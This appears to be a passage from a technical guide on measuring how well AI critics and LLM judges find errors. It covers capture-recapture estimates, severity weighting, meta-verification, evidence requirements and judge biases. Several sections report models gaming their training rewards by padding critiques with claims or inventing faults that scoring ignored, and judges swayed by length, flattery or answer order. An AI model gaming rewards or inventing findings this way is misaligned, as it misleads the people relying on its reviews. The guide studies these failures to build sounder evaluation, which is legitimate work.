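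A better estimate of recall requires an assumption about what share of the unlisted errors the critic finds. If it finds 72%, the same share as for listed errors, then its 18 finds imply 25 unlisted errors. The total is then 125 errors, and recall is 90/125, or 72%. If unlisted errors are harder to find and the critic catches only 36% of them, there are 50, and recall is 90/150, or 60%. An evaluator should therefore use the checked findings for precision but keep the original list as the main basis for recall.

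The same bias affects comparisons between critics. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, compared five AI reviewers with human reviewers on 600 machine-learning papers. They had no complete list of the papers' flaws, so a judge removed the flaws it rated invalid from the human and AI reviews and merged the rest into a reference list. A system called Reviewer2 found 64% of the critical flaws on the list, and human reviewers found 31%. Reviewer2 reports unusually many flaws, and every one rated valid goes on the list, so some of its lead may come from how the list was built. Scoring each reviewer only on flaws that another reviewer found would remove this advantage.

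An overall F1 score also depends on how the evaluator averages. The worked example pools all the findings before calculating F1. Sun and colleagues calculated F1 for each critique and averaged the results, which gave human critiques a score of 64.0. Calculating F1 from the average precision and recall of those critiques would have given 70.2. Two critics' scores are comparable only if the evaluator used the same method for both.

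### Estimating the number of errors

When the number of errors is unknown, an evaluator can estimate it from the overlap between the errors two critics find. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second group and see how many have marks. If most do, the first catch probably included most of the population. Researchers at Bell Labs first applied the method to inspections of software requirements and designs, according to *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999).

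Suppose critic A finds 90 real errors, critic B finds 80, and 60 are the same. B found 60 of A's 90 errors, or two-thirds. If B also finds two-thirds of all errors, then its 80 finds imply a total of 120. The general formula, called the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, is:

Estimated total = (errors found by A × errors found by B) / errors found by both

Here the formula gives 90 × 80 / 60 = 120 errors. Together the critics found 110 different errors, so an estimated 10 remain. A's estimated recall is 90/120, or 75%, and B's is 80/120, or 67%. If the people who compiled the list are treated as one of the two critics, the formula also gives the 125 errors in the worked example (100 × 90 / 72).

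The estimate must exclude false findings. If A also made 30 false findings and B made 20, with none in common, including them would raise the estimate to 120 × 100 / 60 = 200.

The formula can be unreliable when the numbers are small, and it doesn't work at all when the critics have no findings in common. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections by two people and recommend a version by Chapman, which adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. For A and B it gives (91 × 81) / 61 − 1, or about 119.8. If one critic finds nothing, Chapman's version always gives the other critic's count, so the estimate is no evidence that the other critic found everything. For example, *Context Engineering* (2026) applies it to an AI review in which one reviewer found no defects and the other found 12, and gets an estimate of 12.

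### Shared blind spots

Capture-recapture works only if B is as likely to find an error that A missed as one that A found. Suppose the memos also omit 40 liabilities, and neither critic can detect these omissions. The true number of errors is 160, but the critics' findings haven't changed, so the estimate is still 120. A's recall appears to be 75% but is actually 56%.

The estimate of the total number of errors can be too low even if each critic has some chance of finding any given error. For example, if there are 100 easy errors, of which each critic independently finds 80%, and 100 hard ones, of which each finds 20%, then each critic finds 100 errors in total. Both find 64 of the same easy errors and 4 of the same hard ones, so the estimate is 100 × 100 / 68, or about 147, when the true total is 200.

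Human inspectors have the same problem. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several versions of the method on real inspections of requirements documents. They tended to underestimate the number of defects, sometimes by a lot when there were fewer than four inspectors. The paper recommends a version called the jackknife estimator, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

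LLM critics may share more blind spots than people do. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) found that two reviews of a paper overlapped more when a detector flagged both as LLM-written. In PROBE, within a given type of bug, separate runs of GPT-5.6 Luna typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. Using two runs of one model is therefore likely to make a capture-recapture estimate too low, so it is better to pair a model with a person. But the estimate will be too high if one critic checks only arithmetic and the other checks only legal terms, because they will find few of the same problems.

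### Weighting by severity

Recall can be high even when a critic misses most of the serious errors. Suppose 10 of the 100 reference errors in the worked example are serious and 90 are minor, and the critic finds 4 serious errors and 68 minor ones. Its recall is 72% overall but only 40% on serious errors. If a serious error counts ten times as much as a minor one, its weighted recall is (4 × 10 + 68) / (10 × 10 + 90), or 57%.

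The choice of weights is a judgement about how much it matters to miss an error of each severity, so an evaluator should report recall at each level of severity as well as the weighted figure. *RadMatch* (2026), which scores radiology reports, calculates recall separately for critical and urgent findings. It also shows which findings didn't match, so a radiologist can overrule a single decision.

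Precision also needs to be weighted by severity. A false finding has no true severity, so it is sensible to weight it by the severity the critic claimed. The ferry critic's complaint about interest cover would then count as a serious false alarm, because the critic alleged a breach of the bank's minimum.

A finding can be valid but not worth anyone's time. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs that agents reported would remain unfixed for at least ten years. A critic with an adjusted precision of 85% could still take up a credit officer's whole day with trivial findings.

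The severity cut-off can even reverse a ranking. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had models review short Python functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5. All the functions passed a set of visible tests, but some failed hidden ones. One reviewer was GPT-5.6 Terra and the other was a stronger model from the same company as the code's author. Each read every function eight times. The table shows the share of functions that each reviewer flagged at least once:

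| | GPT-5.6 Terra | Stronger model from the author's company |
|---|---|---|
| Serious complaints only: faulty functions flagged | 30.0% | 3.6% |
| Serious complaints only: correct functions flagged | 16.0% | 3.3% |
| Any complaint: faulty functions flagged | 34.5% | 59.1% |
| Any complaint: correct functions flagged | 19.3% | 34.0% |

The stronger model found more problems but rarely rated one serious enough to block the code. An evaluator who counted only blocking complaints would conclude that it found almost none.

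Phan and colleagues report that about 3.6% of the flaws alleged by Reviewer2 were invented, compared with 16.2% for another system, CycleReviewer, and that every invented flaw was minor. These results depend on a small judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. When experienced researchers rechecked a sample, they agreed with the judge on whether a flaw was valid only 78% of the time, so the judge's error rate could be higher than the rates it measured. Agreement on severity was also weak (a kappa of 0.33), so the finding that every invented flaw was minor is hard to rely on.

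### Finding more errors or inventing fewer

A critic can usually find more errors by complaining more, but it may also raise more false or trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues studied this trade-off in CriticGPT. Contractors compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them, and rated how comprehensive each one was, whether it caught a known bug, and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the known bug, but longer critiques were also more likely to contain invented bugs or nitpicks.

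To control the balance, the researchers generated 28 samples for each answer and picked the critique with the highest value of:

predicted quality + length bonus × number of passages criticised

A model trained on the contractors' ratings predicted the quality of CriticGPT's critiques, and longer critiques received a bonus. Raising the bonus produced more comprehensive critiques with more spurious claims, and lowering it did the opposite. At the standard setting, CriticGPT criticised four passages on average. McAleese and colleagues say they do not know which balance between comprehensiveness and spurious claims is best for the people who use the critiques.

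Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote critiques about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented problems. According to OpenAI, a second contractor preferred these assisted critiques to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time.

Repeated reviews also find more errors but raise more false alarms. In Dong's study, one reading by GPT-5.6 Terra caught 10.7% of the faulty functions. Eight readings caught 30.0% but flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. Twenty pooled readings from three groups of reviewers caught 48.2% of the faulty functions and flagged 36.0% of the correct ones. When Dong asked for a review of one step in a scientific program, instead of presenting the whole problem as the task, false alarms on the same code fell from 68.7% to 36.0% and recall fell from 87.7% to 72.8%. Recall is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate and the prompt.

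A model can report more findings without losing precision. When Paina and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning effort from its lowest to its highest setting, its findings rose from 2,027 to 6,636 and its recall from 5.3% to 17.3%, while its precision on the list stayed at about 7%. Someone would still have to check about three times as many findings.

Because F1 combines false claims and omissions into one score, it can hide which kind of error a critic makes. *PSEBench* (2026) tests models on reports of patient-safety incidents and reports precision and recall as well as F1. Frontier models' rule citations were correct 74% to 89% of the time, but the models cited only 52% to 68% of the rules that applied. A bank would check such a critic's work for omissions rather than recheck its claims.

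### F1 as a training reward

Developers also use these scores to train critics, which may then learn to exploit any weakness in the scoring. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to compare two responses, explain their faults and choose the better one. A separate model extracted the main arguments from the trained model's critique and a human critique, then calculated F1 between the two sets of arguments. The trained model received a bonus if it chose the right response and this F1 was above 0.5.

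Wang and colleagues tested several scores on 49 hand-labelled critiques. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, recall on all the human's arguments agreed with the labels 46 times, and F1 on the main arguments agreed 45 times. They chose F1 partly because training on recall tended to cause reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. Recall doesn't penalize extra claims, so a model could raise it by listing every fault it can think of. Models trained with the F1 bonus did better than models rewarded only for choosing the right response.

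Developers can also choose which kind of mistake a critic makes. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) gave a small model different rewards for judging correct and incorrect answers. The model's precision rose and its recall fell, or the reverse, depending on which reward was larger.

### Omissions are the hardest errors to find

An overall recall figure can hide a critic's weakness on one kind of error, most often omissions. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) introduced an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail into sound reasoning about moral situations, each shown as an image with text. Six models that can read images caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the invented details, but only 30% to 68% of the omissions. People did no better, catching 69% of the contradictions, 66% of the invented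 details and 39% of the omissions.

Omissions were also the most common error in the models' unaltered reasoning, so a test set with equal numbers of each type of error would make a critic look more complete than it would be in practice.

With a generic prompt, the critic detected 31% of omissions and raised false alarms on 20% of sound reasoning. A prompt that listed the types of error to look for raised detection to 79% with no increase in false alarms. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%.

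Whether the targeted prompt is worth using depends on how common omissions are. Suppose a bank reviews 1,000 memos, of which 100 omit something important and 900 are sound, and that the critic performs as it did in the study:

| Prompt | Omissions caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 31 | 180 | 15% |
| List of error types | 79 | 180 | 31% |
| Aimed at omissions | 90 | 450 | 17% |

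The prompt that lists the error types is clearly better than the generic one. Switching from the list to the targeted prompt catches 11 more omissions but adds 270 false alarms, about 25 for each extra omission. That could still be worthwhile for liabilities as large as the ferry company's guarantee, but probably not for minor details.

Running the critic again helps less than its average detection rate suggests. Park and colleagues ran a detection test five times on each of 50 pieces of reasoning with an omission, and 71 of the 250 runs (28.4%) caught it. If each run had an independent 28.4% chance of catching the omission, five runs would have caught about 81% of the omissions. Instead, they caught 21 of the 50 (42%) and missed the other 29 every time.

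These results also show that capture-recapture can badly underestimate the total when it uses two runs of one model. Each of the five runs caught about 14 of the 50 omissions, and two runs would share an average of at least 8.7. The formula would then estimate a total of about 23 or fewer, less than half the true number.

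## Checking the critic's reasons as well as its verdict

A critic can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, as the ferry critic would have if it had complained only about interest cover. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had science and mathematics graduate students read critiques written by Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model, of solutions to competition mathematics problems. The verdict was right in 81.3% of the critiques, but 26.0% of the critiques had a right verdict and poor analysis, which missed the real error in a wrong solution or alleged an error in a correct one. About a third of the right verdicts had bad reasons behind them. This share varies a lot with the task and the model. In Mahmud's audit of hardware reviews, 94% of the explanations behind correct rejections named the real defect.

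An evaluator can compare the critic's reasons with an expert's notes, have another model check them, or make the critic supply evidence that a person or a program can test.

### Comparing reasons with expert annotations

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as critics of 888 proofs that other models had written, mostly for university mathematics problems. Experts with PhD-level training marked the first fatal error in each proof, one that breaks the whole argument. They also marked every recoverable error before it, a local slip that a small correction would fix. They didn't have to mark errors after the fatal one, because the argument had already failed.

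One of the proofs is meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. Step 5 confuses two sign conventions, which can be fixed. Step 9 contains a fatal error because it assumes that a shortest curve exists, when the proof shows only that any such curve must be a circle. If the experts had marked only the first error, a critic that objected to the sign in step 5 would have received full credit, and a critic that found the unproved assumption in step 9 would have received none.

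A judge, gpt-oss-120b, compared each critique with the experts' notes. It counted a finding as a match only if the finding named the same step, gave materially the same reason and had support in the text of the proof. It then gave each critique of a flawed proof a mark:

| What the critic did | Mark |
|---|---|
| Found the fatal error and all the recoverable errors before it, with no material false alarms | 1.0 |
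| Found the fatal error, but missed some recoverable errors or raised a few minor false alarms | 0.75 |
| Rejected the proof, but missed the fatal error or raised serious or numerous false alarms | 0.5 |
| Accepted the proof | 0 |

(For a proof with only recoverable errors, the mark depends on how many of them the critic found.) The judge agreed with human experts on 96.7% of these comparisons. Kong and colleagues consider the task fairly easy because the judge is given the experts' answer.

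On verdicts alone, the models rejected an average of 57.5% of the flawed proofs. Marking their reasons lowered that score by 12.3 points, to 45.2%. Scores on valid proofs hardly changed, since a critic that accepts a valid proof has no fault to explain. The overall measure is a balanced F1:

Balanced F1 = 2 × (score on valid proofs × score on flawed proofs) / (score on valid proofs + score on flawed proofs)

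A critic that rejects everything gets zero on this measure but would have beaten most models on the F1 score in CRITICBENCH. Marking the reasons lowered the average balanced F1 by 9.0 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best score, 65.1. The table shows five of the models. Its last column is the score after marking reasons divided by the share of flawed proofs rejected, which gives the average mark for each correct rejection.

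| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Score on flawed proofs after marking reasons | Average mark per correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 0.80 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 0.92 |

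Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most of the flawed proofs, but when it rejected one, it gave the best reasons of the five critics. It may have rejected only the proofs with obvious errors. A bank could trust such a critic's rejections more than its approvals.

We can't tell from the 12.3-point fall how often critics were right for the wrong reason. A critic that rejected every flawed proof for an entirely wrong reason would still score 50%, because the lowest mark for rejecting one is 0.5. Across the 11 models, the average mark per correct rejection was 0.79. That could mean that 43% of them got 0.5 and the rest got full marks, or that none got 0.5 and most got 0.75 for missing a minor slip. An evaluator who wants to know how often the reasons are false should report the share of critiques at each mark as well as the average.

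### Why these critics accept too much

The models accepted 42.5% of the flawed proofs on average and rejected about 15% of the valid ones. In hardware review, most models instead rejected correct modules far more often than they missed bugs. Several differences between the tests could explain the contrast, and neither study was designed to separate their effects.

Kong and colleagues chose proofs that were hard to judge. They had a model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, check each candidate proof several times, and kept those on which its verdicts varied. This removed proofs with crude errors that any critic would catch, so the miss rate on ordinary proofs is probably lower.

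The labels are also stricter, because a proof with only recoverable errors counts as flawed. A critic that notices a sign error, judges it harmless and approves the proof therefore gets no marks. A bank could avoid this ambiguity by labelling separately whether a memo contains an error and whether its recommendation still stands.

The errors also differ in kind. A buggy hardware module contains wrong logic somewhere in a short text, and a specification describes what the logic should do, whereas many of the proofs fail because something is missing. Of the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 51 contained an unjustified logical leap and 14 left out a necessary case or step. These counts fit the evidence that critics are worst at noticing omissions.

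Models also differ in which mistakes they tend to make. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, almost as many as the flawed ones it accepted, while Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 valid proofs and accepted 251 flawed ones. In 94 of its 95 false rejections, GPT-5.5 was too strict, for example by treating a routine omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. Such complaints may describe the proof accurately but exaggerate how much the issue matters.

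A model's skill at writing proofs only weakly predicts its skill as a critic. On 31 problems that Kong and colleagues used for both tasks, models that wrote better proofs tended to reject more flawed proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78). But they also tended to reject more valid proofs, so the correlation between proof-writing skill and balanced F1 was only 0.21.

### Having another model check each finding

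Expert notes are expensive, and a newly arrived memo has none. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a model to check a critic's findings without them. This check, called meta-verification, determines whether the faults the critic reports exist and whether they justify the critic's verdict.

They needed it because of a weakness in how they had trained their critic. The critic read a proof, listed its faults and gave it a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omitted details) or 0 (fatally flawed). Its reward was:

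Reward = format × (1 − |critic's score − experts' score|)

Format is 1 if the answer follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the faults are real. If the experts gave a proof 0.5, a critic that invented a fault and also gave it 0.5 earned the full reward. Shao and colleagues fixed this in four steps:

1. They trained a first critic with the reward above.
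2. Experts read the critic's analyses and gave each one a quality score of 0, 0.5 or 1.
3. They trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict the experts' quality scores.
4. They trained the critic again, with its reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's quality score.

The new reward was:

Reward = format × (1 − |critic's score − experts' score|) × quality of the analysis

Because the terms are multiplied, a good mark on one cannot make up for a zero on another. The critic that invented a fault now gets 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. A critic whose analysis is good but whose score is off by half a point gets 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

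On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the critic's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's own scores for the proofs were as accurate as before. A test of verdicts alone would have shown no improvement. But the critic had been trained to earn high scores from the same meta-verifier, so some of the gain may come from analyses that score higher without being better. Experts could measure how much by grading the analyses without knowing which version of the critic wrote each one.

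In a cleaner test, Kong and colleagues trained one critic with a reward for the right verdict and another with a reward that also depended on its reasons, then compared both critics' verdicts with experts' labels on 94 held-out proofs. The critic also rewarded for its reasons rejected 72.1% of the flawed proofs, compared with 67.3% for the other, and accepted about the same share of valid ones. The difference and the sample are both small, but the model that supplied the reward was not used to measure the result.

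Meta-verification of this kind checks accuracy much better than completeness. If the ferry critic reported only the growth rate and called the memo "flawed", a meta-verifier could confirm that the error exists and supports the verdict without detecting that the critic had left out the guarantee. The judge in Kong and colleagues' test can penalise missed errors only because it has the experts' list.

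### Labelling new cases automatically

Shao and colleagues also used meta-verification to label new proofs without experts. Their reasoning was that checking an alleged fault is easier than finding one, and that repeated reviews of a flawed proof are more likely to catch a real fault than a single review. The procedure works as follows:

1. The critic analyses the proof *n* times.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes *m* separate checks. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm its findings.
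3. If at least *k* of the analyses that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score.
4. If no analysis reports a fault that survives checking, the proof receives a score of 1.
5. In any other case, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Suppose *n* is 8, *m* is 5 and *k* is 2. Six analyses find nothing wrong and two give the proof a score of 0. If at least three of the five checks on each of those two analyses confirm it, the proof gets a 0, even though most of the analyses approved it. If the checks confirm neither, it gets a 1. If they confirm only one, the proof goes to an expert or is dropped from the data.

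This rule replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements. The rule suits a critic that misses faults at random, but it protects less against faults that the critic consistently misses, such as the omissions that Park and colleagues' critic overlooked in every reading. If the critic never notices a proof's fault, the proof scores 1 however many times the critic reads it. A bank that built a test set this way would label memos with such faults "sound", and a better critic that caught the omissions would appear to raise false alarms.

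### Demanding a witness

A meta-verifier's assessment is still an opinion. A stricter rule requires the critic to supply a witness, which is evidence of the error that someone can check without reviewing the whole answer. Examples include a counterexample to a claim, a failing test and a wrong line of algebra. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds a test around this idea for problems too hard for people to grade from start to finish.

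In one protocol, one model writes a question and another answers it. The first model then either accepts the answer or alleges an error and gives a witness (concrete evidence of the error). The two can debate the allegation for up to five turns each, and a panel of other models votes on it. A unanimous vote is final. If the vote is split, people with a master's degree or PhD in mathematics or computer science decide whether to uphold the allegation, reject it or leave it unresolved.

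The experiment used eight models and questions from 44 areas of mathematics. Of about 620 claims that an answer was wrong, the panels unanimously upheld 566, unanimously rejected 10 and sent 44 (7%) to people. People ruled on 186 claims, including those from preliminary experiments, in about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour each. Keeping the human workload this small depends on trusting the panels' unanimous votes, which can be wrong when the models share a misconception.

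Marro and colleagues have a separate category for an answer that is flawed, but not in the way the critic alleges, and they reject the critique in such cases. They would therefore reject a critique that objected only to the ferry company's interest cover, even though the memo is flawed. But a bank should not take the rejection as approval of the memo.

Their rule for mixed critiques is more lenient: one real error is enough for the panel to uphold the critique, even if its other claims are false. The ferry critic's original report would pass because the growth rate was wrong, and the false complaint about interest cover would pass along with it. That does no harm in a contest that only asks whether an answer is wrong. A bank acts on each finding, so it should demand a witness for each one:

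| Finding | Witness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth is wrong | Revenue of €70 million and €74 million in the accounts | Confirmed: growth was 5.7%, not 10.9% |
| Interest cover is below the minimum | Operating profit of €9.6 million and interest of €3.0 million | Refuted: cover is 3.2, as the memo states |
| The memo omits a guarantee | The note in the accounts, plus a search of the memo for any mention of it | Confirmed, if the critic raises it |
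| Management is too optimistic | None that would settle the matter | Unresolved |

A critic can support a complaint about an omission by pointing to the missing material in the source, as with the guarantee, but someone must then search the whole memo to confirm that it was left out. Requiring a witness doesn't help with errors that the critic never raises.

An answer that survives criticism may still be wrong. Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question, and it judged 160 pairs (4.2%) incompatible, so at least one answer in each of these had to be wrong. The rate was 14.5% to 18.3% for pairs that included a GPT-3.5 answer and at most 0.4% for pairs of answers by the four strongest models. The low rate for strong models is encouraging but not conclusive, because two answers with the same mistake would look compatible.

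The method also works only where a critic can point to checkable evidence of an error. Mathematics, code and the arithmetic in a credit memo are good candidates, but a judgement that a market is about to decline is not.

### What happens to findings that nobody can prove

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, applied a strict standard of proof to findings about software. Their main subject is a system that writes programs to grade the work of AI agents, but they also audited existing grading programs, including those for 82 tasks in a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. A critic read about 43,000 lines of code and produced 723 findings. The findings then went through several checks:

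1. The researchers checked that the code cited in each finding existed, which it did for 715 of them.
2. A second model tried to refute each finding from the code alone. Any doubt counted against the finding, and 158 survived.
3. Where a finding implied that the program would misgrade some piece of work, the researchers ran the program on that work. They did this for 70 findings.

For example, one finding that the second model did not reject concerned a program meant to check whether an agent had assigned transactions to the right customers. The program compared only five totals, so it would give full marks even if the agent had assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

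Tests confirmed 36 of the 70 findings and refuted 2. Another 31 tests were inconclusive because the task's own reference solution did not get full marks on the researchers' computers, so a bad score for the trial solution would have been uninformative. The remaining test failed to run.

Keeping only the proven findings gives an accurate list but loses a lot. Under that rule, 27 of the 82 tasks have a faulty grading program, compared with 62 if findings that survived the second model but lack a conclusive test also count. Zhang and colleagues report the two figures separately. Tests neither confirmed nor refuted 120 findings. If only half of these are real, the strict rule discards 60 real faults, more than the 36 it keeps. The 31 inconclusive tests are an especially poor reason to discard findings, because the problem was with the test environment and not the findings.

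An unproven finding should therefore stay unresolved rather than count as false. A bank might settle confirmed and refuted complaints automatically and have a credit officer review unresolved ones that could change the loan decision. It can report the critic's accuracy as a range. In the Veritas audit, between 23% (if only the 36 proven findings are real) and 99% (if all but the two refuted ones are) of the 158 surviving findings were real.

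The second model may also have rejected real faults. The researchers tested only the findings it kept, so nobody knows how many of the 565 it rejected were correct. An evaluator who uses a strict meta-verifier should test a sample of the findings it rejects.

Going by the reasons it gave, it rejected 83% of the 565 because the program was behaving as intended or the finding overstated the severity, and only 4% because the critic had misread the code or invented a number. Checking that a quotation or figure exists would catch few of these false alarms, so the meta-verifier also has to check whether the alleged fault matters.

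The critic's own severity labels are not a good substitute for this check. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports how models labelled their findings when they reviewed another model's work. The models called 19.7% of 771 true findings critical, but also 12.9% of 1,988 false ones. That is about 152 true and 256 false findings, so only 37% of the findings labelled "critical" were true. The label still carries some information, since about 20% of "minor" findings were true. But a bank that escalated every "critical" finding without checking it would mostly be escalating false alarms.

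### Scoring a critique by the revision it leads to

Tang and colleagues judge a critic's reasons indirectly, on the assumption that a good critique should lead to a better answer. In their benchmark, the critic reviews a solution and then writes a corrected one, and its score is the share of corrected solutions with the right final answer. About half of the 2,093 original solutions, which answer mathematics and multiple-choice questions, are already correct, so a critic that approved everything would score about 50%.

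OpenAI's o1-mini did best of the six models, all from 2024, with an average of 65.6%. GPT-4o averaged 55.1%, but it scored 37.0% on one set of science and engineering questions, which means that it introduced more wrong answers than it corrected. The method's main strength is that a false complaint lowers the critic's score whenever it turns a right answer into a wrong one.

The main objection is that a strong model can ignore the critique, solve the problem again from scratch, and get full marks even if the critique was vague or wrong. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this, and their prompt tells the critic to keep the original steps up to the first error and correct the solution from there. They also wrote a check for critiques that solve the problem first or sidestep the errors they identify. They didn't make the check a compulsory part of the benchmark because 98 of 100 critiques followed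 the required format in a manual review.

Following the format is weak evidence that the model used the critique, because it can write a plausible critique, copy the early steps and still reach the answer independently. The score also depends only on the final answer, so a revision that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning gets full credit, which repeats the original problem. The score can also be unfair to a good critic. If the critic correctly identifies a gap but doesn't know how to fill it, the revision fails and the critique gets no credit.

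An evaluator can measure the critique's contribution by having a separate model revise the same work with and without it. Suppose the reviser corrects 60 of 100 flawed memos when it sees only the memo and the accounts, and 72 when it also sees the critique. The critique has added 12 corrections. The same comparison on sound memos measures the harm. If the reviser introduces errors into 3 of 100 sound memos without the critique and 10 with it, the critique has led to errors in 7 more memos. The reviser should be the model that will revise the work in practice, because a weaker model may be unable to act on a good critique and a stronger one may not need it.

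## How LLM judges go wrong, and how to test one before using it

Most of the scores described so far depend on a judge to decide whether a finding matches a reference error, whether an unmatched finding is real, and whether an explanation names the true defect. If the judge wrongly accepts the ferry critic's complaint about interest cover, the critic's measured accuracy rises from 50% to 100%.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judgement errors from judgement biases. A judge makes an error when it lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess the work, for example because it cannot calculate interest cover. It is biased when something irrelevant shifts its verdict, for example if it accepts a complaint for being long and sounding certain. An ordinary accuracy test can miss a bias. A judge that favours length will score well if the long complaints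 in the test happen to be the true ones.

### Measuring a bias

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, from pairs of answers that people had already ranked. They planted a cue in favour of the worse answer and checked whether the judge switched to that answer. Seven of the 12 cues concern style: length, citations, attractive formatting, assertive wording, flattery, emotional tone and concrete detail. For these, Gemini 2.0 Flash removed the feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one, keeping the content the same as far as possible. Two cues add misleading context, such as a statement that most people prefer the worse answer. Another puts the worse answer first, and the last two add a statement of the writer's gender or race to the better answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro rechecked the pairs with altered answers, and the researchers dropped those where its verdict differed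 from the human ranking, which left 4,504 pairs.

The bias sensitivity rate is the share of right verdicts that a cue turns wrong:

Bias sensitivity rate = verdicts right before the cue and wrong after it / verdicts right before the cue

The table shows the 11 judges that write out their verdicts. The last four columns give the bias sensitivity rate.

| Judge | Accuracy before the cue | All 12 biases | Length | Assertive wording | Position |
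|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 11.2% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 11.8% | 22.5% | 11.6% | 7.9% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 12.3% | 30.5% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 80.4% | 12.4% | 13.0% | 9.0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 22.2% | 41.2% | 17.7% | 45.8% |
| Selene-1-Mini | 75.2% | 23.9% | 23.9% | 43.8% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 26.9% | 36.2% | 23.3% | 30.0% |
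| JudgeLM-7B | 53.4% | 31.6% | 59.1% | 26.3% | 31.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 66.0% | 35.3% | 52.8% |
| Auto-J-13B | 65.6% | 38.5% | 73.8% | 45.5% | 15.5% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 66.1% | 42.4% | 51.2% | 68.4% | 30.8% |

Selene, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, which were trained specifically to judge, were all more biased than the five general-purpose models at the top of the table. Zhou and colleagues also tested seven reward models, which give a score without an explanation: three from the Skywork series, three built on Llama 3.1, and GRM-Llama3-8B. Their bias sensitivity rates ranged from 11.4% to 26.6%. Accuracy alone would not have separated one of the Llama models from one of the Skywork models, because both were 83% accurate before the cue, but their bias sensitivity rates were 23.3% and 11.4% respectively.

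The lowest rates in the table probably overstate the bias. After a cue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to incorrect ones, but it also changed 291 incorrect verdicts to correct ones, which a cue favouring the worse answer should not cause. Many of these changes were probably close calls. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 correct verdicts to incorrect ones and only 118 the other way, so its bias is clear.

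Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, separate bias from chance by sending each original prompt twice. They then calculate the excess:

Excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change when the same prompt is repeated

If a judge changes 12% of its verdicts when two answers swap places and 9% when it receives the same prompt again, its position bias is only 3 points. Subtracting the second rate matters for current models. On one of the two question sets, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts when it received an identical prompt.

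### Position, length, citations and tone in 2026

Lukassen and colleagues used this measure in October 2026 to compare two judges from 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) with five from 2026 (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Each judge answered about 15,000 prompts that asked which of two answers was better.

Position bias has almost disappeared in newer judges. It arises because a model reads the answers in order, so it processes the second in light of the first. Swapping the answers produced an excess of 37 and 21 points for the two older judges, and at most 6 points for the newer ones.

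Padding often accompanies thorough work, so a model can learn to treat it as a sign of quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five newer judges penalise it, and they favoured the better answer less when the researchers padded it. The usual test pads only the worse answer, so a judge that penalises padding looks robust or even accurate. An evaluator therefore has to pad both true and false findings.

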